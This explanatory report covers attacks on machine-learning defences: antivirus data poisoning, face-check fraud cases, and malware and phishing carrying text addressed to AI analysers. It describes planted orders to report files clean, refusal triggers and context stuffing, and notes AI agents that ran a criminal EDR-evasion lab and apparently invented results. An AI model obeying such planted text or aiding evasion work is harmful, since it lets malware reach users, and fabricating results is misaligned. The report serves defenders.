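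Other companies confirmed the attacks but not who was behind them. AVG's former technology chief told Reuters that waves of bad samples had arrived about four times a year for about four years, ending in early 2013. Avast's chief operating officer, whose staff had found doctored network drivers, suspected that skilled malware writers were targeting the industry for fun. Both spoke in April 2015, before the accusation became public. Antivirus companies had discussed the attacks privately in Berlin in October 2013. According to Eugene Kaspersky, some participants thought another antivirus company might be responsible, while others suspected a powerful attacker who wanted to adapt malware to the leading products.

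Sharov doubted the accusation. He questioned its timing, amid growing tension between the United States and Russia, and argued that this kind of attack cannot work against a company that analyses every file itself. He ran a direct competitor, so he had no obvious reason to defend Kaspersky Lab, although his own company had carried out a similar test. His argument about file analysis explains why some companies were vulnerable, but not who sent the files.

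The 2010 demonstration shows that Kaspersky Lab knew how false verdicts spread and resented being copied, but not that it carried out the later attacks. In the demonstration, the company itself labelled useless files as malicious and told journalists what it had done, whereas the later attacker concealed their identity and altered copies of programs that people used. The attacks are well documented, but no one has proved who was responsible. The public case against Kaspersky Lab depends on claims by two anonymous former employees and on leaked emails whose authenticity the company questioned.

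### Does a signature generator learn?

A company that blocks a file because its competitors do is applying a rule, such as "flag whatever three trusted competitors flag". A false verdict changes the rule's input but not the rule. The 2010 demonstration fits this description. The other companies flagged the files that Kaspersky Lab had labelled, and Kaspersky Lab didn't report that they had started to flag different ones.

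Microsoft's signature generator is closer to a learning system. It derived a pattern automatically from example files, and that pattern then misclassified a genuine program. Vassilev and colleagues count a 2006 attack on a generator of worm signatures among the first attacks on training data, and it would be odd to treat Microsoft's case differently. However, a signature may be based on very few files, or even one, while a spam filter learns from thousands of messages. The attack therefore takes less effort, and its success is weak evidence of how easily somebody could corrupt a statistical model.

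Kaspersky Lab's false positives of 2012 fit the definition at least as well. The company's system stored labelled examples and judged new files by their similarity to them. Textbooks describe this kind of method, called nearest neighbour, as one of the simplest forms of machine learning. It isn't clear whether the company's engineers would have used that term, or how much of the comparison they had written by hand.

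On this broad definition, the cases of 2012 and 2013 are successful poisoning attacks. Microsoft's was an attack on training data that caused false positives, but it was hardly an availability attack in the strict sense, because the antivirus software remained usable. If only statistical classifiers count as learners, both cases should be excluded, because neither company said that the altered files had changed such a classifier.

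### The case called VirusTotal poisoning

MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI systems that includes a case called "VirusTotal Poisoning". In *added VirusTotal case-study*, keithmanville (2020) entered the case in ATLAS's forerunner, crediting Christiaan Beek and the threat research team at McAfee, an antivirus company. McAfee had noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family, a group of related programs that lock a victim's files and demand payment. Somebody had uploaded many variants to a sharing platform within a short time. Their code was between 74% and 98% similar, and all of them had the same compile time, the recorded time at which source code is turned into a program.

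A tool had generated the variants from one original, and some of them could not run. Several antivirus companies still assigned them to the ransomware family. According to the entry, the variants then poisoned the data that machine learning models use to recognise this family.

The entry gives no evidence for that last step, since it names no model and no verdict that changed after retraining. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in another database, also classes the case as poisoning, but it lists only VirusTotal as affected, and VirusTotal distributes files and other companies' verdicts. The labels were not plainly false either, because a broken copy of a ransomware program is still a copy of ransomware.

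Such uploads could do harm in principle. Suppose a company has 200 varied samples of a malware family and takes in 800 near-copies of one of them. A model trained on all 1,000 would mostly learn the features of that one sample and might become worse at recognising the others. But the attack would have little effect if the company removed near-duplicates before training.

The person who made the variants did so deliberately, but their purpose is uncertain. They may have wanted to corrupt training data, find out which changes escaped detection, or simply try out the tool. The case shows that several companies can end up labelling a flood of generated files as malware, but not that a machine learning system was the target or that any such system later became less accurate.

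### Testing malware in private

VirusTotal shares uploaded files with antivirus companies, so criminals have good reason not to use it to check whether antivirus products detect their malware. Scan4you sold them a private alternative. According to the Justice Department, it let users upload files anonymously and promised not to share anything, whereas legitimate scanning services share data about uploaded files with the antivirus industry. A customer could scan a program, change it if a product flagged it, and scan it again before using it on a victim.

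In May 2018, a US jury convicted Ruslans Bondars, who operated Scan4you, on charges that included conspiracy to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. A judge later sentenced him to 14 years in prison, according to the Justice Department announcement *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. Similar services continued to operate after his conviction, and in 2025 authorities seized AVCheck, another service on which criminals tested malware.

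These services are strong evidence that attackers deliberately probe detectors, and that enough of them do so to support a trade. They are weaker evidence about attacks on learned models, because a customer learns which products flagged a file but not whether a signature, a heuristic or a learned model was responsible. Researchers could isolate the learned model when they tested a detector from the company Cylance, but a criminal only needs the whole product not to flag the file. Testing changes the malware, not the detector, so any effect appears later, on a victim's computer, where an investigator may have no way of telling that the file was tested first.

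A criminal can also test malware in a private laboratory. In June 2026, Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* described one that the security company Sophos had discovered. Its owner was testing malware against endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which monitor what programs do on a computer as well as examining files. Sophos linked the activity to data theft and to an active ransomware group that it declined to name. It found the laboratory only because malicious files from a testing directory had set off alerts on a computer in a customer's network.

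The attacker ran Sophos's product on one virtual machine, CrowdStrike's on another, and no EDR product on a third. The unprotected machine presumably let the attacker tell malware that a product had blocked from malware that simply didn't work. The attacker also tested against Microsoft Defender. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, coordinated several other agents that read published security research, extracted attack techniques from it, set up and ran the experiments, and wrote reports on them. A payload generator with nearly 80 modules supplied the files for testing more than 70 evasion techniques. The attacker had apparently told the model that the project was a red-team exercise, an authorised test of defences.

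According to the laboratory's own documentation, the modules became more and more successful with repeated testing, but the test data that Sophos examined didn't support this. Sophos thought that the language models had probably invented some of the results. The documentation is therefore less reliable than an attacker's internal records would normally be, since criminals have little reason to deceive themselves. The finding shows that the laboratory probed three companies' products in a deliberate and organised way, with AI agents doing much of the routine work, but not how often any of the products failed or whether a learned component was at fault when one did.

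## Police and court records of deceived face checks

People who open a bank account or claim a benefit online often have to photograph an identity card and then take a selfie. Software compares the two, as a clerk would have done in person. A fraudster who passes this check in somebody else's name usually leaves a victim and a record of payments, which give police more evidence than a malware writer's private tests do.

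### Matching a face and checking that it is live

A remote identity check usually has two steps that rely on machine learning. Liveness detection checks whether a live person is in front of the camera, and face matching checks whether the selfie shows the same person as a reference picture, such as the one on an identity card. Chen, Ma and Ma (2019), in *Biometric Authentication Under Threat*, called liveness detection the Achilles' heel of the process, because face data was leaking and fraudsters' AI tools were improving.

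For matching, a model converts each picture into a list of numbers. It has learned from many photographs to produce similar lists for pictures of one person and dissimilar lists for strangers. The program then calculates how similar the two lists are and applies a threshold:

accept if similarity of selfie and reference picture ≥ threshold

Suppose two pictures of the same person typically score 0.8, pictures of strangers score 0.1, and the threshold is 0.6. Lowering the threshold would let more impostors through, and raising it would turn away more genuine customers. No threshold can establish that the reference picture is genuine. If that picture comes from a card the applicant photographed, a separate check has to verify the card.

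Attackers can get a false face into the system in two ways. In a presentation attack, they show the camera a printed photograph, a mask or a screen. In an injection attack, they replace the camera's signal with pictures the camera never took. A testing laboratory's director, quoted in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, said that good liveness detectors easily recognise a screen, and that this gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

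An injected video still has to get past the liveness detector. When one succeeds, the system has usually both accepted a signal that didn't come from the camera and classified the face in it as live. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2023) examined systems in which a phone takes the pictures and a server verifies them. They noted that researchers had mostly studied the models and given much less attention to the procedure around them.

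### Using the victim's face

Prosecutors in Shanghai described an injection attack on a government tax platform. Two people surnamed Wu and Zhou had bought high-definition portraits and personal details on an online black market, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. They animated the portraits so that the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. One suspect said the phone's camera never started and the platform received the prepared video instead. The group's shell company could then issue false tax invoices to clients.

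Prosecutors put the total value of the invoices at more than 500 million yuan, or about $76 million. Someone who sells a false invoice typically charges a fee smaller than its face value, and the state loses tax. However, an entry in an incident database, AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), describes the total as $77 million that the pair had "fraudulently" collected. Press accounts of the case include neither the pair's profit nor the number of times they tried to pass the face check.

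The face-check fraud came to light because investigators were already looking into the false invoices. *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (Yuan 袁, 2021), a newspaper report on a briefing by the prosecutors, adds that the people involved had used the same method to help others get past checks in payment, security and government apps. The court convicted them of misusing personal data. *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* (Zhu) reports that two people went to prison, with fines of up to 70,000 yuan.

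The tax platform's face matcher probably matched the face correctly, since the video showed the person whose identity the pair were using. The platform failed by accepting a video that did not come from the camera, and its liveness check failed by accepting an animated photograph. It is not public whether the liveness check was a learned model or a simple rule that looked for a nod and a blink. AVID files the case under adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit a trained model's peculiarities, but the prosecutors' account gives no evidence of one.

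In April 2021, police in Hefei broke up a group that made animated faces from still photographs for people who wanted to register phone cards under other names. A suspect said a video cost only 2 to 10 yuan, according to Xinhua's *一段段逼真的视频竟是伪造的* (2022). Police in Hubei province had already arrested three people who tricked children into revealing their parents' WeChat passwords and then used animated pictures of the parents to pass the app's face check, according to Sixth Tone's *Scammers Busted Using Face GIFs to Steal From WeChat Accounts* (2020).

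Chinese courts were still dealing with such cases in 2025. In June, the country's top court published illustrative cases on personal data, including one about a man who in 2021 had started buying face images of about 130 people and had also acquired software (Cao, 2025, *Personal data breach made criminal offense*). A man in Nanjing received four and a half years in prison for using face-swapping software to get into 23 people's accounts on a financial platform, according to *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (OECD, 2025). He had bought the personal data of 1.95 million people but stole only 15,996 yuan, about 700 yuan per account. The OECD labels this incident summary as AI-generated, so its figures are less reliable than the prosecutors' figures from Shanghai.

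A loss after a face check doesn't prove that anyone deceived the check. Caixin's *The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams* (2022) describes a Beijing resident who lost 430,000 yuan in June 2021, although her bank was supposed to verify the transfer by facial recognition. A caller posing as a police officer had persuaded her to move the money into a newly opened account, which the swindlers then emptied. Her story doesn't show how they got past the bank's check.

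### One successful face swap in Hong Kong

In August 2023, Hong Kong police announced their first arrests of people who had used face-swapping software to apply for loans. Superintendent Dicken Ko said the group aimed to get past facial recognition in online applications (RTHK, 2023). Police initially arrested six people, and the total later rose to nine. Police had found the group through their own intelligence work, according to the Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a June 2024 reply to a legislator.

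The group obtained HK$70,000 with a face swap, though summaries usually attribute its full HK$200,000 to deepfakes. It used the identity cards of at least eight people to open 54 bank accounts and submit up to 90 loan applications. Police told The Standard that lenders granted four of the applications, for HK$200,000 in total, and that the face swap worked once (*Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program*). Lo's *Hong Kong police arrest 6 in crackdown on fraud syndicate* reports that the group used face swaps in at least 20 applications and that the successful one brought in the HK$70,000.

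The other HK$130,000 therefore came from applications in which the face swap either played no part or wasn't what persuaded the lender. The software deceived a face check in the successful application, but police didn't say whether that lender used a liveness detector or, if it did, whether the software fooled it. The 19 or more failures are just as hard to interpret, because a lender may have recognised the fake face or rejected a forged proof of income.

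Hong Kong police recorded only three deepfake fraud cases between the start of 2023 and the end of May 2024, including the loan fraud. In the other two, employees joined faked video conferences and believed they were talking to a senior executive. One of these cost a company about HK$200 million, a thousand times the total of the loans, and the swindlers had to deceive only people, not an automated face check.

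### Using one's own face on a false document

Eric Jaklitsch, a New Jersey man, claimed California unemployment benefits in other people's names. ID.me, a private company, verified claimants' identities for the state. Jaklitsch submitted forged driving licences and photographs of himself in a curly wig, according to an affidavit quoted in the Sacramento Bee's *Zookeeper, Chauffeur Among 78 Phony IDs Used By Man In Benefits Scam* (2022). He looked the same in at least 78 claims, whatever the age or sex of the person he impersonated. The state approved about 68 of these claims and lost more than $900,000.

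By the time a judge sentenced Jaklitsch, prosecutors had raised their figures to at least 180 false claims between October 2020 and December 2021, over $7.5 million sought and at least $3.4 million in losses, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California, in *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*. The sentence also covered a separate fraud against a federal loan programme. In the announcement, prosecutors said only that Jaklitsch had submitted false information to ID.me, without mentioning the wig or a face check.

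The forged licences probably carried Jaklitsch's own picture. If so, the face matcher worked correctly each time, because the man in the selfie was the man on the licence, and a liveness detector would have been correct to pass him too. The error was then in accepting the forged licences, and the wig may have made little difference. In the trade press, FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig* presented the case as a new reason to question the accuracy of face verification.

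ID.me found him through an internal investigation and referred the case to federal authorities. The company's method isn't public, but an operator could expose such a fraud by comparing each new applicant's face with those of all earlier applicants. This is harder than comparing two pictures because false matches accumulate. If the matcher wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of strangers, a search among a million earlier applicants produces about ten false matches for each honest new applicant, and somebody has to examine them.

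In April 2025, Hong Kong police arrested eight people suspected of putting deepfaked portraits on identity cards that their owners had reported lost. Ma reports in *Hong Kong banks urged to use government platform to combat deepfake applications* that 30 of the group's 44 attempts to open bank accounts succeeded, and that the group laundered more than HK$1 million. Francis Fong, of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, told the newspaper that banks have no file of everyone's face, so a false card can pass if its details are consistent.

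That October, police arrested 22 people from another group, which had made 23 applications to seven banks and payment platforms and opened 19 accounts. The Standard's *Police dismantle AI driven fraud syndicate arresting 22* reports that the group used the accounts to apply for loans and credit cards worth about HK$220,000, that police linked the accounts to at least 14 other frauds with losses of HK$1.68 million, and that about HK$190 million in criminal proceeds passed through the group's 18 dummy accounts. Only the HK$220,000 relates to applications made in the stolen identities, and it is the amount requested, not necessarily the amount received.

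It is less clear in this case whether the face matcher failed. The Hong Kong government's *Measures to tackle identity theft of members of public*, a June 2026 reply to a legislator, states that the group replaced the portraits on the cards. If so, the matcher correctly paired a fraudster with his own picture. But police had said in October that the group combined its members' features with those of the real cardholders, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong loan scammers using AI to alter identity card photos*. A blended portrait might, for example, score 0.65 against both the fraudster and the cardholder. It would then pass a threshold of 0.6 and fail one of 0.7, so the matcher's threshold would have contributed to the fraud.

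To counter altered identity cards, regulators intend to start testing chip checks for remote account opening in 2026. The government's identity app, iAM Smart, can read the chip in a card and compare the data with immigration records, so altering the printed portrait would no longer help. An official photograph alone would not have stopped the Shanghai pair, whose videos showed the right faces, but requiring the physical card might have. Registration for iAM Smart is voluntary, so banks will still need another way to check some customers.

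### What the success rates can show

| Case | What the fraudsters falsified | Attempts | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong loans, 2022–2023 | The selfie, by face swap | At least 20 | 1 | 5% or less |
| California benefits, claims in the affidavit | The driving licence | 78 | About 68 | 87% |
| Hong Kong accounts, arrests of April 2025 | The identity card | 44 | 30 | 68% |
| Hong Kong accounts, arrests of October 2025 | The identity card | 23 | 19 | 83% |

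Falsifying the document worked far more often than falsifying the selfie. This is consistent with the machine-learning steps being harder to deceive than the check on the card, but four groups of criminals are weak evidence. The cases are also hard to compare, because a lender has more reasons to refuse a loan than a bank has to refuse an account, and face-swapping software improved between 2023 and 2025. Investigators start from existing accounts and payments, so they may miss attempts that a bank rejected immediately.

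These percentages measure how often institutions gave approval at the end of a process that included a document check, one or two machine learning steps and perhaps an employee, so they are not any model's error rate. Police and prosecutors published no similarity scores and named no model, but they gave evidence of intent and, in California and Hong Kong, the amount of money involved.

These records do not show how often such fraud happens. Hong Kong's government told the legislator in 2026 that police keep no breakdown of identity misuse by method. The Shanghai pair had been operating since 2018, and a group that did not sell anything as conspicuous as false tax invoices might never have been noticed.

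### Testing against injected video

Laboratories have long tested liveness detectors against presentation attacks under an international standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, but no equivalent existed for injection attacks, according to ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks*. In October 2024, the European standards committee CEN approved one, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024). It is a technical specification for provisional use, initially valid for three years. Companies must follow it only if a regulator or customer requires it.

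The specification, whose Swedish edition is SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), requires a laboratory to test genuine users as well as attacks. Without that requirement, a product could score perfectly by rejecting everybody. The vendor iProov claims in *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* that its product blocked every injection attempt during 40 days of independent testing and wrongly rejected 1.3% of users. At that rate, a bank with a million honest applicants would turn away 13,000 of them, at least on the first try.

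The international standard ISO/IEC 25456 was still a working draft in mid-2026, with publication planned for 2027. It builds on the European specification and will probably give more weight to complex attacks, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. The testing laboratory iBeta has begun offering tests against the European specification (Biometric Update, *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099*, 2026). The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, has added its own injection requirements, according to Biometric Update.

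A product that passes both kinds of test should be harder to deceive with the method used in Shanghai. CEN's specification excludes presentation attacks, so a buyer concerned about screens and masks as well as injected video needs both results. A bank would still not know from either result whether the product can recognise an altered identity card. A fraudster who puts his own picture on somebody else's card can sit in front of the camera as himself, so a liveness detector has nothing false to detect.

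## Malware and phishing that address the AI reading them

Since 2025, security companies have been finding malware that contains sentences addressed to an AI model, so its writers clearly intended to target one. By contrast, someone who swaps the portrait on an identity card may not know whether a model or a clerk will check it. The target is also clearer than in most of the spam and antivirus cases, though the effect is often unclear.

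### How a language-model analyser works

In a language-model analyser, an ordinary program first extracts text from the suspicious item, such as the source code of a script, the readable fragments of a compiled program or the full code of an email. It places this text after a request from the operator, for instance to act as a malware analyst and decide whether the file is dangerous. The language model then writes an answer, which another program converts into a verdict or an analyst reads.

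Companies use these tools because language models are good at tasks that fixed rules handle badly. Cohen (2026) writes in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* that a model can work through deliberately scrambled code and explain in plain English what it is meant to do. Cohen works for JFrog, which sells software security products.

These attacks exploit the same weakness as all prompt injection. The model receives the request and the file as one run of text and may mistake a sentence in the file for part of the request. Cohen compares this to SQL injection, an old attack in which a website passes a visitor's input to its database and the database executes part of it as a command. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. According to ESET's September 2026 article *GuardBreaker*, language models have no equally reliable way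 to separate the two.

Attackers can add such text to malware with almost no effort. Source code often contains comments, which are notes for human readers that the computer skips when it runs the program, so adding one doesn't make the malware less effective. Padding a spam message with ordinary words, by contrast, weakens its sales pitch.

### Four aims

The simplest kind of text addressed to an AI is a false claim that the file is harmless. FRUITSHELL, a short script from January 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, opens with a comment to AI systems that describes the script as a harmless calculation nobody needs to analyse. Fetterman (2026), of Cisco's security research group Talos, points out in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* that the script contains no such calculation.

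Other malware authors order the model to drop its task and report that the file is clean. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early example, which the security company found in June 2025.

Some attackers want the model to refuse. Companies that offer language models add guardrails, which check inputs and outputs and block dangerous subjects. An attacker may include a request for help with nuclear weapons in malware, hoping that the guardrail will stop the model before it can report the malware. Cohen describes the aim as preventing any verdict, whereas older tricks try to get the malware declared clean.

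Attackers can also add text in bulk. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so a tool may have to cut off part of a very long file. Even when the whole file fits, the model may give too little weight to a few harmful lines among thousands of harmless ones. ESET mentions a package whose author repeated one stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the window before the model reached the malicious script.

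A defence against one of these attacks may not stop another. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would ignore an order in a file, but a false claim could still mislead it. Separation also wouldn't prevent a refusal, because the guardrail checks the whole input, as Cohen explains. Nor would it enlarge the context window.

Whether a refusal helps the attacker depends on how the program around the model handles it. If the program treats a missing answer as "nothing found", the malware gets through, which makes this an integrity attack. If it holds the file until someone examines it, the attacker has only delayed the defender, though enough such files could make the tool unusable.

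### From copied comments to working attacks

Fetterman treats FRUITSHELL as the first malware of this kind. In the 15 months after its first upload to VirusTotal, Talos found FRUITSHELL's comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors. None was a version of FRUITSHELL, and they ranged from simple scripts to part of an advanced collection.

The comment's popularity is weak evidence that it works, since criminals often copy code from each other and lose nothing by keeping a comment. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one evasion text to a named red-team instructor, who teaches people to carry out authorised attacks. The text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use by attackers. The article doesn't name the text, but the description would fit FRUITSHELL's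 comment, and Assured (2025) lists FRUITSHELL as publicly available. Some of the people who reused the comment may have copied it from a public script without testing it.

Another early case is hard to date. In February 2024, somebody uploaded a package that imitated a popular programming tool to npm, a public registry of ready-made JavaScript code. It had 18,988 downloads and was still available in December 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). Koi Security found unused text in version 1.2.1 that told the reader to forget everything it knew and vouched for the code. If the author added this text in a later version, it may be more recent than FRUITSHELL.

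The download count doesn't show that the text deceived an AI, because programmers can install a package that no AI has checked. In the only recorded encounter between the package and a security tool, Koi Security's detector flagged it because of the text.

Check Point's sample from June 2025 looks like an experiment. An anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded it to VirusTotal. It collected data from the computer but only printed it on the screen, and set up resources that it never used. Hendrik de Bruin of Check Point told The Stack that it was below the level of state hackers. Check Point Research could only speculate about the author's motives, which might have been practical interest, curiosity or a personal statement.

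By 2026, such texts were appearing in working attacks. In March, Cloudflare, which runs small programs for customers on its servers, noticed a surge in scripts that misused those servers to relay internet traffic. One script contained thousands of repetitive lines, in several languages, meant to convince AI reviewers that the code was safe (Cloudflare, 2026).

In June, malware that steals programmers' credentials and copies itself to other projects reached PyPI, the Python equivalent of the npm package registry. StepSecurity, which sells protection for software development, named this the Hades campaign. It was part of Shai-Hulud, a longer series of attacks on both registries. SC Media reported that Socket, a company that checks software packages, counted 473 affected package files in the latest part of the series.

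Accounts of the text at the top of the Hades files differ. StepSecurity describes an order to ignore the code below and report the package as clean. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis that describes fake system instructions combined with content that would trigger a safety policy. Tom's Hardware adds that the malware's author asked for biological and nuclear weapons. Cohen examined a Shai-Hulud sample from npm and found no request in its text to report the package as clean. The attackers may have put different texts in different packages, or combined the order with content meant to make the AI refuse in a single text.

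The Hades malware also planted instructions in the settings of AI coding assistants so that the assistants would start it. StepSecurity lists 14 AI tools whose files the malware looked for. Planting these instructions is a different technique from deceiving an analyser, but it makes it unlikely that the text at the top of the malware's files was just a joke.

The case with the most capable attacker became public at the end of August. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety guardrails*, ESET found a refusal trigger in a script from UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that typically attacks the transport and energy sectors. The group has passed targets on to Sandworm, hackers linked to Russian military intelligence. The script is tied to UAC-0099 because it installed MATCHBOIL, malware that only this group uses. ESET named the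 trick GuardBreaker and wrote in September that the group had used the script against a target in Ukraine.

ESET concluded that UAC-0099 had planned for the possibility that the target's defences included an AI system. This is plausible because the group's malware checked for well-known analysis programs running in other recent attacks. But ESET inferred the purpose from the comment itself. Neither account names a product that the comment worked against, and the target may not have used a language model.

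By October, Fetterman had traced these techniques through 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. Talos searched for them with CAIRN, a tool that looks for signs of AI-related text in file metadata, so it may have missed text that its searches weren't designed to find. The newer samples were more elaborate. In the Talos newsletter *Making sure the checks get printed*, Cadieux (2026) mentions "template spraying", a technique for deceiving particular language models. He also notes that one family, MANTLEMAZE, exploits vulnerable drivers to disable EDR products, so its developers evidently didn't rely on the text alone.

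### Filler text in phishing emails

Phishers have been hiding less conspicuous text in their emails. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, described two examples in May 2026. A fake cloud storage warning contained the text of a real Adidas newsletter, and a fake health insurance message contained a passage from a romance novel. The phishers had formatted these passages so that recipients would see only empty space, but a program reading the email's code would find the text.

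Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, but a newsletter gives no instructions, so the trick is closer to the word stuffing that spammers have long used against spam filters. Hidden irrelevant text is widespread in malicious email, according to Cisco Talos, and it might be meant for a word-counting filter as much as for a language model. Sublime's own AI analyser described the romance passage as an attempt to get past spam filters. The phishers certainly meant to deceive software, but it isn't clear from the emails which kind.

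Sublime's product flagged both emails. "We did not see it work," Wescott told IT Brew, though he could imagine situations where it would. He had seen a few dozen different examples in the week of the interview. Explicit commands to a model, the form familiar from headlines, made up less than 1% of what Sublime was seeing.

*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026), published in June, describes a phishing campaign that came closer to that form. Below the visible message, the emails contained a block of text that imitated data from a web browser and then continued in the voice of an AI assistant. Scholten and Filar think the phisher wanted a model to mistake the sentences in that voice for its own thoughts. Sublime's analyser flagged these emails too.

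A phisher might also have included that block by mistake while using a browser's AI assistant to write the email. The block reads like the background information that such an assistant receives along with a user's question, and it ends without a full stop. Scholten and Filar themselves suggest that part of it could have served as a tracking code. An extortion email that Sublime Security described is less ambiguous, since it contained commands meant to make a language model ignore the threatening content.

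### How often the text changes the answer

Check Point Research gave its sample to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both continued the analysis and did not follow the instruction. The sample's text was clumsy, so this was an easy test.

Talos's result is less reassuring. Fetterman reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. In his newsletter, Cadieux applies this figure to the techniques in general, but Fetterman reports it only for the best ones, so the average technique must have done worse.

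The effect of the text depends on how often the same models would have cleared the same files without it. If they miss 10% of the malware anyway, 35% is an increase of 25 percentage points, but only 5 points if they already miss 30%. It also matters whether a refusal counts as a success for the attacker, because a careful operator wouldn't let a file through without a verdict from the model.

A 35% success rate could be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If three packages each have an independent 35% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%. Packages with the same text would not be independent, since text that fails against a model once will probably fail again. But an attacker who publishes hundreds of packages, as in the Shai-Hulud attacks, can vary the text.

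After the discovery in March, Cloudflare's researchers took 100 scripts that the company had confirmed as malicious or abusive. About half were phishing pages, and about a third relayed traffic. The researchers inserted false assurances into the scripts as comments, producing 23 variants of each, and asked seven language models for verdicts. The test also included a comparison with unaltered scripts. The researchers made 18,400 calls to the models in total. Seven models and 23 variants of 100 scripts account for 16,100 of these, so the rest must have been additional or repeated runs.

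| Condition | Malicious scripts detected |
|---|---|
| Most vulnerable model, no added comments | 90% |
| Most vulnerable model, with comments | 67% |
| All models, the group of files with the most effective comments | 53% |
| Largest files, with or without comments | 12–18% |

For the most vulnerable model, the comments raised the share of missed scripts from 10% to 33%. But in an earlier test with short extracts, most of the cheaper models were more likely to flag extracts that contained exaggerated assurances. In the larger test, one of these models flagged 91% of the scripts when they contained the most comments. The thousands of repetitive lines in the script that Cloudflare found in March may therefore have made some models more likely to flag it.

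File size affected the results more than anything in the comments did. Programmers often bundle their own code with large third-party libraries, so the few malicious lines make up a tiny part of the file. The largest files also exceeded every model's context window, so the researchers had to shorten them, which may in some cases have removed the malicious lines. File size probably also explains part of the 53% in the table, because of how Cloudflare defined that group of files.

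Large files hurt detection most in Cloudflare's test, but a large file is no evidence of malicious intent, because honest programmers also use large libraries. A comment addressed to an AI usually is evidence of such intent. The figure for large files is also less certain than the others. Cloudflare notes that these scripts are generally smaller than other software, so few of the 100 can have been that large.

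All 100 scripts were malicious, so the detection rates don't show how many harmless scripts the same models would block. Cloudflare also used labels instead of the models' names, so other researchers can't repeat the test on the same models.

Cohen tested the refusal trigger by giving one Shai-Hulud file to several models through chatbots, programming interfaces and a coding agent, and to a model on his own computer. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every setting. Gemini's guardrail blocked it through the programming interface but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the malware and the planted text.

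In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the suspicious code before the guardrail replaced its answer with a refusal, so the attacker interrupted a correct analysis without deceiving the model. Cohen tested a single file in June 2026 and expects the results to change as companies adjust their guardrails. The trial shows that a real attacker's text can suppress an answer, but not that any commercial scanner let the file through. That would depend on how the scanner handled the refusal.

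All these measurements come from security vendors. JFrog and ESET have an interest in showing that a language model alone is not enough, since both sell other forms of detection. Sublime sells an AI analyser, so it has an interest in publishing attacks that its analyser caught. An independent laboratory could test several commercial analysers on the same files, with and without the hostile text, and include harmless files to count false positives.

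### Keeping the file from deciding the verdict

Talos and JFrog advise operators to treat everything inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. Cohen recommends clearly marking where the file begins and ends in the request and telling the model that everything between the marks is material to examine. This should make instructions in the file less effective, but the marks are only text, and the model may still follow instructions that appear between them.

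An operator can go further by limiting the effect of the model's answer, for example by letting a language model raise a file's risk score but never lower it. A planted assurance that the file is safe could then, at most, remove the model's contribution, and the other detectors' findings would still count. This would cause more false positives, because the model could no longer clear a harmless file that a crude rule had flagged.

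The hostile text can also help defenders. Fetterman argues that they can always detect it because it must be in plain text for a model to read. Cadieux advises security teams to search programs for commands addressed to analysis systems and to treat such commands as suspicious.

Adding hostile text to malware could backfire if a separate rule detects the text. Suppose a model misses 10% of malware without the text and 35% with it, and the rule recognises the text in 80% of the files that contain it. If the two kinds of miss are independent, only 7% of the files with the text (35% × 20%) get past both the model and the rule, compared with 10% of the files without it.

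But the rule would need to recognise many kinds of text. A weapons request needn't mention an analyser, and a passage from a novel contains no command. Some harmless files also contain instructions for AI, such as the settings programmers use to guide their coding assistants. A match is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a file, but blocking every match would produce false positives.

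Cohen advises operators never to count a refusal as a pass. They should instead send the file to another kind of automated analysis, to a sandbox (an isolated computer on which the file can run safely) or to a person. It would make sense to do the same with a file that the model could only partly read, since the unread part might contain the malware.

Sending every refusal to staff for review could overwhelm them. If a service checks 20,000 packages a day and its model refuses 0.5% of them for innocent reasons, staff have to examine 100 packages a day. An attacker who uploads 1,000 junk packages containing a refusal trigger in one day raises that day's total to 1,100. Automated checks would have to handle most of the refused packages first. A second language model could help, because several models in Cohen's test analysed the file that others had refused.

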